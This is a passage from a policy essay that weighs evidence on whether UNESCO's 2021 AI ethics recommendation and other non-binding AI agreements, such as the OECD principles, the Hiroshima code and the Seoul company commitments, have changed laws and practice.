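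Two UN agencies are again doing similar work in the same countries, as UNESCO and the World Health Organization did with bioethics committees. If both agencies study a country and its government then passes a law, each agency can list the law as a result of its work.

UNESCO's donors give a rough idea of where the assessments took place. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has paid for work in 15 countries, starting with Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. Japan has paid for work in 24, through projects aimed at Africa and small island states. The European Commission is supporting the 18 pilot countries. If no country appears twice, that makes 57, about two-fifths of them in Japan's projects. UNESCO has therefore put much of its effort into countries with few existing rules on AI. Judging by Kenya, such a text has the best chance of making a difference in those countries.

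Dependence on donors is also a risk. When UNESCO's budget fell sharply in 2012, its bioethics programme produced no new committees for two years. The United States rejoined in 2023, bringing significant extra funds, but in July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

### Laws in four countries

The checks that distinguished Mexico's borrowing from Brazil's polite citation also apply to AI laws: when work on the law began, whether it contains distinctive material taken from UNESCO's text, and what else could explain the law.

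Chile offers the strongest evidence of an effect on policy. It published its first national AI policy in October 2021, a month before the General Conference adopted the recommendation. UNESCO's assessment was meant to provide advice for updating that policy, and the government published an updated version in May 2024. Given the timing and the assessment's purpose, UNESCO may have improved the content of the new version. But the decision to update the policy can't be credited to UNESCO, because the government had already made it when it asked for advice.

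The Chilean government sent an AI bill to Congress in the same month. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans those in the top category, as the European Union's AI Act does. UNESCO's recommendation has no such scheme. To find out how much UNESCO influenced the bill, a researcher should first check whether the presidential message introducing it mentions the recommendation, then look in the articles for provisions that the EU law lacks, and finally ask the drafters.

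Chile published a new data protection law in December 2024, after an assessment had criticised how the country managed data. This timing is not good evidence that the assessment led to the law, because the bill had been in Congress since 2017, four years before the recommendation was adopted.

Kazakhstan has gone further by putting an AI law into force. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a comparison of 178 countries by a consumer technology site, reports that the law took effect in January 2026 and broadly follows the principles of the EU act, but in less detail. The law bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, detects their emotions without consent or carries out social scoring. It also requires labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, and lets copyright holders refuse to have their work used for training.

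Social scoring is the only one of these bans that matches a specific prohibition in UNESCO's text, and the European Commission had proposed banning it in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO's vote. The rules on vulnerabilities and emotions have close counterparts in the EU act. The EU act is therefore a much more likely source for the law as a whole than UNESCO's recommendation. Countries also have a commercial reason to copy the EU act, because companies that sell AI in Europe must follow it, and if the law at home is the same, exporters don't have to work under two systems.

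El Salvador's legislature created a national AI agency in 2025 through a law to promote the technology. According to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*, UNESCO prepared its readiness report with the agency. The agency must therefore have existed before the report was finished, so the report can't have led to its creation. The country's laws on data protection and cybersecurity, which the assessment treats as strengths, were also already in place.

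The arrangement also raises a question about independence. A Salvadoran agency whose job is to promote AI helped assess whether the country was ready for ethical AI, and the result placed El Salvador among the region's leaders. That may be accurate, but it would be more convincing from an assessor with no stake in the result. Nigeria's bioethics committee has the same problem with independence.

India went through an assessment without moving to a general law on AI. UNESCO held consultations there with the electronics ministry from 2024, and in November 2025 the government published governance guidelines that relied mainly on existing legislation. The recommendation allows measures other than laws, so this outcome doesn't mean the assessment failed. But it shows why assessments should never be counted as laws.

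There is no public evidence from any of the four countries as good as Mexico's Article 103 Bis, where the drafters reproduced a sentence that only UNESCO had written. The comparison is a little unfair, because Mexico's chapter came 14 years after the genome declaration and the AI recommendation is only five years old. But governments have been legislating on AI much faster than they did on genetics, so the recommendation has already had many chances to shape those laws.

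### Claims by national commissions

Other evidence of influence comes from UNESCO's national commissions. iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* reports on an event at which Gabriel Ariza Cera, of the Colombian commission, explained how his country had already built the recommendation into its strategies and policies. His account is worth following up, but the commission's task is to promote UNESCO's work, and in Kenya and South Africa the commission sat in a different part of government from the officials who wrote the rules. The account should be confirmed with the Colombian ministries that drafted the policies.

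The Deutsche UNESCO-Kommission's *UNESCO-Empfehlung zur Ethik Künstlicher Intelligenz*, which sets out ways to implement the recommendation in Germany, reached the Bundestag as a committee paper. Most of the bioethics texts do not seem to have got that far. The paper calls the recommendation a text of international law. This is true in the sense that states negotiated it under UNESCO's constitution, but a member of parliament could easily conclude, mistakenly, that Germany was obliged to follow it. The EU's AI Act binds Germany directly, which also left little for UNESCO to add.

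### New bodies, powers and budgets

National ethics committees were the best result of the 2005 bioethics declaration. The AI recommendation has produced nothing equivalent so far, partly because of its wording. Article 19 of the declaration calls for ethics committees, but the AI recommendation mentions an ethics commission only as one of several mechanisms that could help with monitoring. Others include observatories and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

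UNESCO trained each new bioethics committee for three years, whereas its spending on AI has mostly gone to studies. These may recommend that a government set up a body, but they don't provide a secretariat or teach the members how to run a meeting. This could change, because the third McGovern project includes follow-up to finished assessments and a comparison of their findings.

Many governments have created AI offices, institutes and councils since 2021 for their own reasons, so the existence of these bodies does not by itself show compliance with the recommendation. An assessor should apply the tests that separated working bioethics committees from those that existed only on paper. El Salvador's agency passes the first test because it has a basis in law. The harder questions are whether it has the power to refuse a ministry's AI project, how it divides its budget between supervision and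 promotion, and whether it has published an opinion that the government disliked. If an agency had a large budget but could not refuse any project, it would be poor evidence of compliance, even though it would show that the government was interested in AI.

### Who has used the impact assessment

The recommendation comes closest to practice in the ethical impact assessment, because the assessment deals with a real system and the people it affects. In November 2025, nearly three years after its launch, UNESCO was piloting the assessment in 18 countries. The ITU catalogue lists it among the tools for UNESCO's project in Africa and small island states.

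It is much harder to find out what anyone has used the questionnaire on, because there seems to be no public list of the AI systems assessed, the problems found or the decisions that followed. The most useful evidence would be one well-documented case in which a public body filled in the questionnaire and then changed or cancelled a project. An assessor would learn more from ten such cases than from another 50 readiness reports. Some public bodies may have done this and kept the results confidential, particularly if a supplier objected to publication, but a confidential assessment can't support the claim that the recommendation is working.

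UNESCO has broader data on companies. With the Thomson Reuters Foundation, it studied public disclosures and survey answers from 2,972 firms in 11 sectors. According to UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice*, 44% reported having an AI strategy and one in ten had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* adds that impact assessment and worker protections were uneven.

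These numbers are sobering, and they are more credible because an agency published them about its own field. But companies that commit to a framework may not be committing to UNESCO's, and companies that say nothing in public may still carry out assessments. The survey shows how little most firms disclose, but it provides almost no evidence of the recommendation's influence on them.

The provision against social scoring and mass surveillance should be an easier test because it is specific. When UNESCO presented the text in November 2021, the news agency IPS pointed out that some of UNESCO's member states were known to use AI for surveillance, often of minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" during the negotiations but named no country.

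Those governments joined in adopting the text anyway. They either meant to stop, thought their systems did not amount to mass surveillance, or expected no consequences. The third explanation fits what happened with other UNESCO texts that no gatekeeper enforces. No government appears to have since announced that it was closing a surveillance programme because of paragraph 26. The reporting duty and the readiness assessment are unlikely to reveal a violation, because both depend on the government's own cooperation. Journalists, courts and human rights groups are better placed to find one.

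### What outside observers found

Two large surveys compare countries' AI policies and are useful for checking UNESCO's account. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign and research group in Washington, has published one of them every year since 2021. The sixth edition (CAIDP, 2026) covers 90 countries in 1,739 pages and had nearly 1,500 contributors.

CAIDP is less independent of UNESCO than it may appear. It has included implementation of the recommendation among its metrics since the 2022 survey. The web page for CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) says that many countries carried out the readiness assessment, "signaling progress" on the recommendation. The page also carries an endorsement from the UNESCO official in charge of the programme, who says UNESCO is proud to be CAIDP's partner. When a government agrees to an assessment, UNESCO adds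 it to a total and CAIDP treats it as a sign of progress, so both are reporting the same fact.

CAIDP also tends to give credit for commitments. In April 2025 it counted 41 countries as having endorsed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, more than a year before anyone ratified it. Similarly, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, by Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues at CAIDP (2026), praises the recommendation and its two tools for helping governments identify gaps in their institutions, but names no gap that a government then closed.

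Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* describes CAIDP's findings. Agreement on principles such as transparency and fairness is nearly global, but the pace of implementation and enforcement remains the main difficulty. CAIDP is a UNESCO partner, so it had reason to report faster progress if it had found any.

The second survey, the Global Index on Responsible AI, suits the purpose better because it looks separately for a framework and for evidence that it is being carried out. Its second edition covers 135 countries. The average score was about 35 out of 100, according to the summary in EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the researchers found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in the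 Global South (mostly poorer countries).

In the countries where UNESCO has concentrated its assessments, a framework is slightly more likely to have no visible effect than to have one. Some of the missing evidence may be hard to find from abroad, as it was for African bioethics committees without a working website. But the gap between what the frameworks say and what has been done is too wide for that to explain it fully.

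The index also found that countries' frameworks had grown rapidly. Those in the Global South covered an average of 4.7 of its topics, up 88% from 2.5 in the first edition. In richer countries the average rose 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. These percentages are misleading because the poorer countries started so low. They added an average of 2.2 topics while the richer ones added 2.9, so the gap widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. UNESCO's supporters could still reasonably point to the growth in the Global South, where most of the assessments took place. Binding protections remain scarce there, however, according to the summary.

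We can't tell from these averages why the frameworks appeared. In the same years, generative AI spread around the world, the EU passed its AI Act, and other organisations published their own principles. Stanford HAI's yearly review, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), includes among the main policy events of 2025 three that have obvious explanations not involving UNESCO: the first parts of the EU act took effect, Britain planned to criminalise AI tools for making child abuse images, and an American order withdrew earlier AI directives with the aim of strengthening the country's dominance in the field.

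Researchers could get closer to an answer by combining the two sets of data, which nobody appears to have tried. Among countries that scored about the same in the index's first edition, they could compare those that had a finished readiness report with those that had none, to see which group added more frameworks and showed more evidence of implementation by the second edition. The comparison would still favour UNESCO somewhat, because a government that asks for an assessment probably already plans to act. If the assessed countries still did no better, that would be strong evidence that the reports were changing very little.

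UNESCO is not well equipped to do this work itself. MOPAN (2025), a network of mostly donor governments that reviews international organisations, found that UNESCO had become better at influencing policy and had strengthened its evaluation office, but that its monitoring still needed indicators of outcomes, meaning changes in the world rather than reports and meetings. UNESCO's evaluators had made much the same criticism of the bioethics programme eight years earlier.

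## The record of other non-binding AI agreements

UNESCO's recommendation is one of dozens of non-binding texts on AI. Some of the others have a better-documented record, mainly because outside researchers have scored the companies that signed them.

The table puts the same questions to each kind of agreement.

| Agreement | Who promised | What they promised | Who checks | What anyone can refuse those who ignore it |
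|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles, 2019 | 48 states and the European Union | Trustworthy AI and policies to support it | The OECD, from what governments tell it | Nothing |
| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Organisations that choose to take part | To manage the risks of advanced AI | Nobody; the OECD publishes what they send | Nothing |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Governments | Mostly general aims | Nobody | Nothing |
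| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | To publish a safety framework and follow it | Outside researchers | Nothing at first; some laws now require a framework |
| UN resolutions and Dialogue, since 2024 | UN member states | General aims | Nobody | Nothing |

The last column is almost empty. Ethics committees, regulators and journals can stop a researcher who ignores the Declaration of Helsinki, but hardly anyone has that power over a government or company that ignores these texts.

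### A definition that became law

The OECD's principles have had one clear success, their definition of AI. The 2019 version describes an AI system as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to pursue objectives set by humans. The US Congress copied this definition, changing little more than a comma, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act's next sentence, on how such systems work, closely follows a 2019 description by the OECD's expert group.

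*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces the OECD's definition of AI into Colorado's 2024 AI law, the US standards agency's risk framework and the EU's AI Act. One chapter of the handbook says the EU used the 2019 version. But the act refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", a phrase the OECD introduced only when it revised the definition in November 2023. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also uses the OECD's wording.

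In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from the OECD's work. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything available for UNESCO's AI recommendation, which has its own, much longer description of AI systems.

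The OECD's definition of AI spread because every law on AI needs a definition, and copying this one didn't require any ministry to change what it did. Companies that sell in several countries also had reason to prefer a common wording. Cavello and colleagues heard from legislative staff and found that drafters often reuse definitions whole or with light changes, even in laws with very different goals. The OECD also kept its definition usable by revising it. It added "content" to the list of outputs so that the definition clearly covered systems such as ChatGPT, and said it timed the revision to help align the definition with rules then being written in the EU and Japan. UNESCO has not revised its declarations in this way.

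Drafters who copied the OECD's definition also copied its weaknesses. Sun and colleagues argue that successive OECD texts blurred the line between an AI model and the system built around it, although the EU act gives different duties to the providers of each. The distinction can determine who is held responsible for harm. In a Chinese case over an app called AlienChat, the court held the app's developers responsible for obscene output because parts they had added to the model had elicited it. The definition also varies between jurisdictions. The law firm White & Case points out that the EU's version is not identical to the OECD's and that several American states have written their own.

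A country can also adopt the definition and ignore the principles. The OECD relies mostly on a database of national AI policies to find out whether governments follow them. It drew on the database for a first report on implementation (OECD, 2021). A second report, *The state of implementation of the OECD AI Principles four years on*, used what countries had submitted by May 2023 and describes national strategies, the bodies that oversee them and the different approaches to regulation. These descriptions are useful to an official looking for a model to copy, but governments supplied the information about themselves, as they do for UNESCO.

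In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published an index meant to measure both a country's AI capabilities and its progress with the principles. Like UNESCO's readiness assessments, it mixes resources with compliance, so a good score doesn't show that a government follows the principles.

### Who reported under the Hiroshima code

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The following year it asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The result is a questionnaire, open since February 2025, in which organisations describe how they manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers online.

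As of the end of November, the OECD's public list contains 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed in both years. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The OECD invites everyone to update their report annually, but about 16 of the 25 organisations from the first year reported again in the second. Amazon and SoftBank are among those that did not.

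The OECD also published a list of pledges, against which compliance can be measured. When it launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, the OECD (2026) named 55 organisations that had promised to fill it in, and asked for reports by 1 September for inclusion in its next analysis. Six months after the launch, about 20 of the 55, or 36%, were on the list of reports. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had pledged but was not listed. Most of the organisations had not yet kept their promise, although filling in a questionnaire about itself is about the easiest promise a company can make. Some may still file, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

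The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much of the AI industry takes part. Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, reported in both years and counts as much towards the total as Microsoft.

EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* summarises the OECD's analysis of the first reports. Many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding and reducing risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The OECD says on its site that it does not review or verify what organisations send, though these descriptions may well be true. It also offers a brand to recognise organisations that take part, but states that the brand does not certify compliance with the code.

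The reports are still useful because a journalist or a former employee can compare a company's account with what it did. A company that has publicly described a testing procedure will also find it harder to deny later that it was supposed to have one. UNESCO's 2005 bioethics declaration never produced even this limited accountability.

### Declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. Governments and companies also reached an agreement there on testing new models. Britain turned its existing AI taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time, and several other countries then set up their own institutes. As with UNESCO's declarations, the most tangible result was a new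 body. The summit was only partly responsible for the British institute, because the taskforce had already been operating for four months.

The clearest failure in the series dates from the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Governments there agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A threshold would mark the point at which a model's abilities become a severe risk unless someone takes precautions, for example when it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The governments hoped to have proposals ready to discuss before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Neither the Paris declaration nor the one adopted in New Delhi a year later contains any thresholds.

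The subject was difficult, but the way the summits work made failure likely. They have no permanent secretariat, so nobody was responsible for drafting the proposals. The deadline fell at a meeting hosted by a different government. That host, France, wanted to discuss investment and open access as well as danger, and India then moved the focus to economic development. No government lost anything by letting the promise lapse, and none had to explain in the later declarations what had become of it.

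Support for the declarations grew as their commitments weakened. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 61 signatories for the Paris declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. The published text of the New Delhi declaration lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, along with the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

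In the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026), the signatories "take note" of something six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit. His government could endorse the declaration the same week because nothing in it conflicted with that position.

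### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies' promises at Seoul were far more specific than the governments'. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework, or policy for dealing with severe risks, before the Paris summit. Most of these frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, under which a company will take certain measures if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Each company was to set the thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

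These commitments had named signatories, a definite product and a deadline, so outsiders could check them on the day.

In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, checked whether the 16 companies had kept their promise. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of it. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Nine months later the position was a little better. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), 20 companies had signed by then, and 12 of them (60%) had a framework, the most basic thing they had promised. The eight without one included all three from China.

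The deadline probably helped. OpenAI and Anthropic had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments can't explain those. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the frameworks it identified were announced in 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February, just before the summit. It is hard to think of another reason for three competitors to publish at the same time. None of UNESCO's declarations set a date by which anyone had to publish anything, and none has had an effect so clearly visible in the timing of what followed.

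The safety frameworks that companies published scored poorly in a 2025 assessment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. In many frameworks, the company wrote that it "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some later versions were weaker than earlier ones, and the companies did not clearly explain why.

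The median score of 18% measures companies' written policies against a deliberately high benchmark, which members of the same team had developed in earlier work. It is not the rate at which companies kept their word, because the Seoul commitments never asked for most of what the researchers looked for, and a company may do more or less than its policy says. The most useful figure is probably 54%, the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12. Companies could therefore triple the median score by adopting practices already found among them.

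Companies' conduct can be measured more closely against an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that 16 of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

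Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. These low scores partly reflect the method, because companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and only one of the eight commitments required public reports. Meta, which scored zero, was giving many of its weights away. The scores are best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm. Overall, that share was still only about half. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House set up no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress.

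The Seoul text repeated all eight White House commitments in a single paragraph, including the one on model weights, so nine companies made that promise twice. Seven months after Seoul, four of the nine (Cohere, IBM, Inflection and Meta) still scored zero on it, with no public evidence that they were keeping it.

Some of the Seoul commitments have since acquired legal force, which is also how the Declaration of Helsinki gained much of its influence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague,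 since a commitment that says a company "may consider" a measure is almost impossible to breach.

### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two broad resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the one in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China led the one in July, on helping poorer countries build their capacity. That December the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, stressing that international law applies to it. Like most General Assembly resolutions, these do not bind states, and the Assembly assigned nobody to check whether states carry them out.

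The UN has since put more effort into institutions. A 2025 resolution created a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. About 1,500 delegates attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to China's *National Business Daily* (2026), and discussed the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

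The panel presented a preliminary report written in three months. Hickok and colleagues say it documents violations of human rights, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Such a report can give governments a common set of facts, which they lacked in the quarrels over cloning. But the panel studies AI and its effects, not whether particular states have kept their promises, so it can't replace a monitoring body.

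Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes the outcome of the Dialogue as a series of calls, including one for a shift "from abstract ethics to concrete implementation". It reports no commitments by governments, but Secretary-General António Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a fund, a training network and an initiative on AI's environmental effects. These are only five months old, so the useful questions for now are who has signed the pledge and who has paid into the fund. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027 according to Xinhua's Chinese service, would be a natural occasion to ask them.

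Song Haitao, a panel member from the Shanghai AI research institute, told the meeting that most poorer countries lack the means to assess AI systems or audit their safety. If so, more declarations won't help them much, because a government that cannot test a product has no good grounds for refusing it.

### Does repetition help?

New texts appear faster than anyone can follow up on the old ones. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) lists on a single page declarations and statements from the Nordic and Baltic countries, southern Africa, Mercosur, the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation and south-east Europe, among others. In 2026, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue closed, China issued a chair's statement from its own conference in Shanghai. One likely reason for the duplication is that rival powers like to host their own meetings, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits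 reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests.

Two more agreements followed in September, a week apart, both connected with UNESCO. On the 8th, ministers from 25 countries, including Brazil, Britain, Egypt and Honduras, signed a declaration on AI in education. According to Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), they pledged to promote and monitor AI in schools while protecting children's interests, their cognitive development and teachers' rights. On the 15th, a closed ministerial session at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Riyadh adopted a declaration on international cooperation. It stressed the importance of continuing to build on the 2021 recommendation and asked UNESCO to give states more help with national strategies, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026).

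Repeating the same principles in several agreements can be useful. Customary law develops partly through such repetition by states, and a principle that appears in 20 texts is harder to dismiss as one organisation's opinion. Ministers who missed earlier declarations may also notice a later one. Repetition helped the OECD's definition spread, because each law that used it gave later drafters another reason to use it.

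But the definition spread in nearly the same words, and much of the repetition took place in binding laws. Without such repetition, commitments can disappear, as the thresholds promised in Seoul did from the later summit declarations. Three months after researchers counted eight Seoul signatories without a framework, the Indian government announced a new set of company commitments. The two main ones were to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both are worthwhile, but neither addressed the missing frameworks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that dangers people had discussed urgently in the corridors "didn't make it to the official outcome".

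On this evidence, repeating commitments in new agreements more often divides effort. Every new text needs negotiators and publicity, and it lets governments and companies point to something recent instead of the promise they have not kept. The Riyadh declaration could have avoided this by asking states for the reports they already owe UNESCO on the 2021 recommendation, but the news accounts mention no such request.

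The education declaration has better prospects, although it has fewer signatories and covers a narrower subject. In many countries the education ministry decides or strongly influences which software public schools may buy, so some of the ministers who signed can refuse a product that doesn't meet the standard they agreed on. The first sign that they take the declaration seriously would be a purchasing rule that cites it or a company losing a school contract because of it.

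## What the bioethics record predicts for AI

The argument from bioethics to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. UNESCO's bioethics declarations had limited and uneven effects.
2. The main reasons were that nobody could refuse anything to those who ignored them, that states did not have to report on them, and that they largely repeated standards people already used.
3. Non-binding AI agreements have the same features.
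4. These agreements will therefore have similar effects: some new bodies, a few borrowed phrases in laws, and little change in what researchers and companies do.

There is good evidence that the declarations had little effect on research practice, but much less evidence about their effect on law. Hardly anyone who answered Langlois's questionnaire in Kenya and South Africa used UNESCO's texts. But nobody has searched most countries' statutes for phrases borrowed from the declarations, like those in Mexico's, so the declarations may have influenced more laws than anyone knows. The effects were uneven. UNESCO helped 17 countries set up a bioethics committee, but most bans on germ-line editing probably did not come from the declarations.

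It is harder to establish why the declarations had so little effect. The lack of a gatekeeper is the best-supported explanation, because the Declaration of Helsinki and the Bermuda rules were also non-binding but changed practice once regulators and funders enforced them. The lack of reports has less support as an explanation, because states do report on UNESCO's culture texts, yet UNESCO's governing bodies spend little time on the results. Missing reports probably better explain why we know so little about the bioethics declarations than why so little happened. The evidence that the declarations did little because they repeated existing standards comes mainly from two countries. The 2005 declaration achieved more in Kenya, which had few rules, than in South Africa, which had many.

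AI agreements share only some of these features. Almost no one can withhold anything from a government or company that ignores them. But states have to report on the 2021 recommendation. Although at least 84 public and private initiatives had published AI principles by 2019, according to Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), very few countries had an AI law for the recommendation to repeat when states adopted it. Most countries were therefore closer to Kenya's position in 2005 than to South Africa's, which is a reason to expect somewhat more of the AI recommendation. That advantage is shrinking as governments copy the EU's AI Act.

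### Reports, attention and European law

Three differences favour AI agreements over the bioethics declarations. The clearest in law is the duty to report, but there is still no public figure for how many states have reported.

The most striking difference between AI and bioethics is political attention. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General called on governments to put AI safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Hickok and colleagues treat even the choice of the next Secretary-General as a decision about AI. This kind of attention makes it easier to get money and ministers' time, and UNESCO's bioethics declarations never had it.

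But people can care about AI without caring about the recommendation. Most countries that banned cloning after Dolly the sheep did not need UNESCO to do it. Attention to AI also leads to competing texts. Arab News' *UNESCO can be 'moderator' in AI debate* (2026) reports that UNESCO's director-general, Khaled el-Enany, has proposed that the agency become "a true moderator in this global debate". Moderating a debate is different from checking whether governments did what they agreed to in 2021.

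The third difference is binding regional law, though bioethics also had some in the Oviedo Convention. The EU act goes further because it applies directly to companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, and allows large fines. It makes companies much more likely to follow rules like those in the recommendation, but the recommendation is less likely to be the reason they do. Governments will therefore probably have regulated AI further by 2030 than the bioethics record suggests, but the effect of UNESCO's text will probably be about what that record suggests, or smaller.

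### Who builds AI and who can stop it

Other differences make the outlook worse for AI. Governments run or fund many of the hospitals and universities where medical research takes place, whereas private companies build most AI. The largest developers are in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and most of the 193 states that adopted the recommendation host none of these large developers. Those states can regulate sales or refuse to buy. Their purchasing decisions matter because, as UNDP points out, AI enters public administration through procurement and vendors' platforms. In many countries this is happening while the government is still assessing its readiness.

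AI also has no general system of prior approval. A drug company needs permission before it treats the first patient in a trial, but in most countries an AI company can release a model without it. China is a partial exception, since companies there must register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The EU will require checks on high-risk systems before sale, though companies will do most of these checks themselves.

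The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, has repeatedly left and rejoined UNESCO.

| Date | US status |
|---|---|
| 1997 genome declaration | Outside, having left at the end of 1984 |
| 2003 genetic data declaration | Member again since the same month |
| 2005 bioethics declaration | Member |
| 2021 AI recommendation | Outside since the end of 2018; attended the talks as an observer |
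| December 2026 | Member until 31 December |

The coming U.S. departure from UNESCO is the country's third in the agency's 80-year history, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*. The U.S. State Department (2025) objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and its focus on the UN's development goals. At the end of September 2026, the Chinese news site ifeng still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington had announced it would leave.

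Membership has mattered less to American law than one might expect. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act while the country was a member, but UNESCO had no visible influence on it. A member can also weaken a text, as the American delegation did in 2005 when it pressed to delete the reporting clause. Still, the departure means that the United States will no longer owe UNESCO reports on AI and that UNESCO will lose American money. The financial crisis of 2012, when the bioethics programme produced no new committees, began after Washington stopped paying its dues over Palestine's admission. Cottiero and Haggard (2025) note in *Here We Go Again* that administrations of both parties have opposed that admission. A new president would therefore not remove the grievance, although the Biden administration rejoined despite it.

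The last problem is that AI products can develop much faster than countries have acted on UNESCO's declarations. Mexico copied the genome declaration into its health law 14 years after UNESCO adopted it, and Nigeria took about as long to set up its bioethics committee. At that pace, the first close copy of the AI recommendation would appear in 2035. A new drug can take a decade or longer to develop, but WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) finds that an AI product can go on sale as little as 12 months after the research behind it comes out. ChatGPT appeared a year after the General Conference adopted the recommendation.

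UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told the Riyadh forum that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace," according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The Secretary-General's one-year deadline is half the time the recommendation took from mandate to vote. General principles can outlast a particular technology, but most governments will write their first AI laws in the next few years, and a principle that reaches drafters in 2035 will be too late to shape those laws.

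### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, noticed in 2019 that statements of AI ethics had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. He gave four reasons why such principles would achieve less in AI than in medicine:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a professional duty to put the patient's interests first. Developers' companies answer first to their shareholders.
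- Medicine has a long history in which abuses led to detailed norms. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no common account of what a good developer does.
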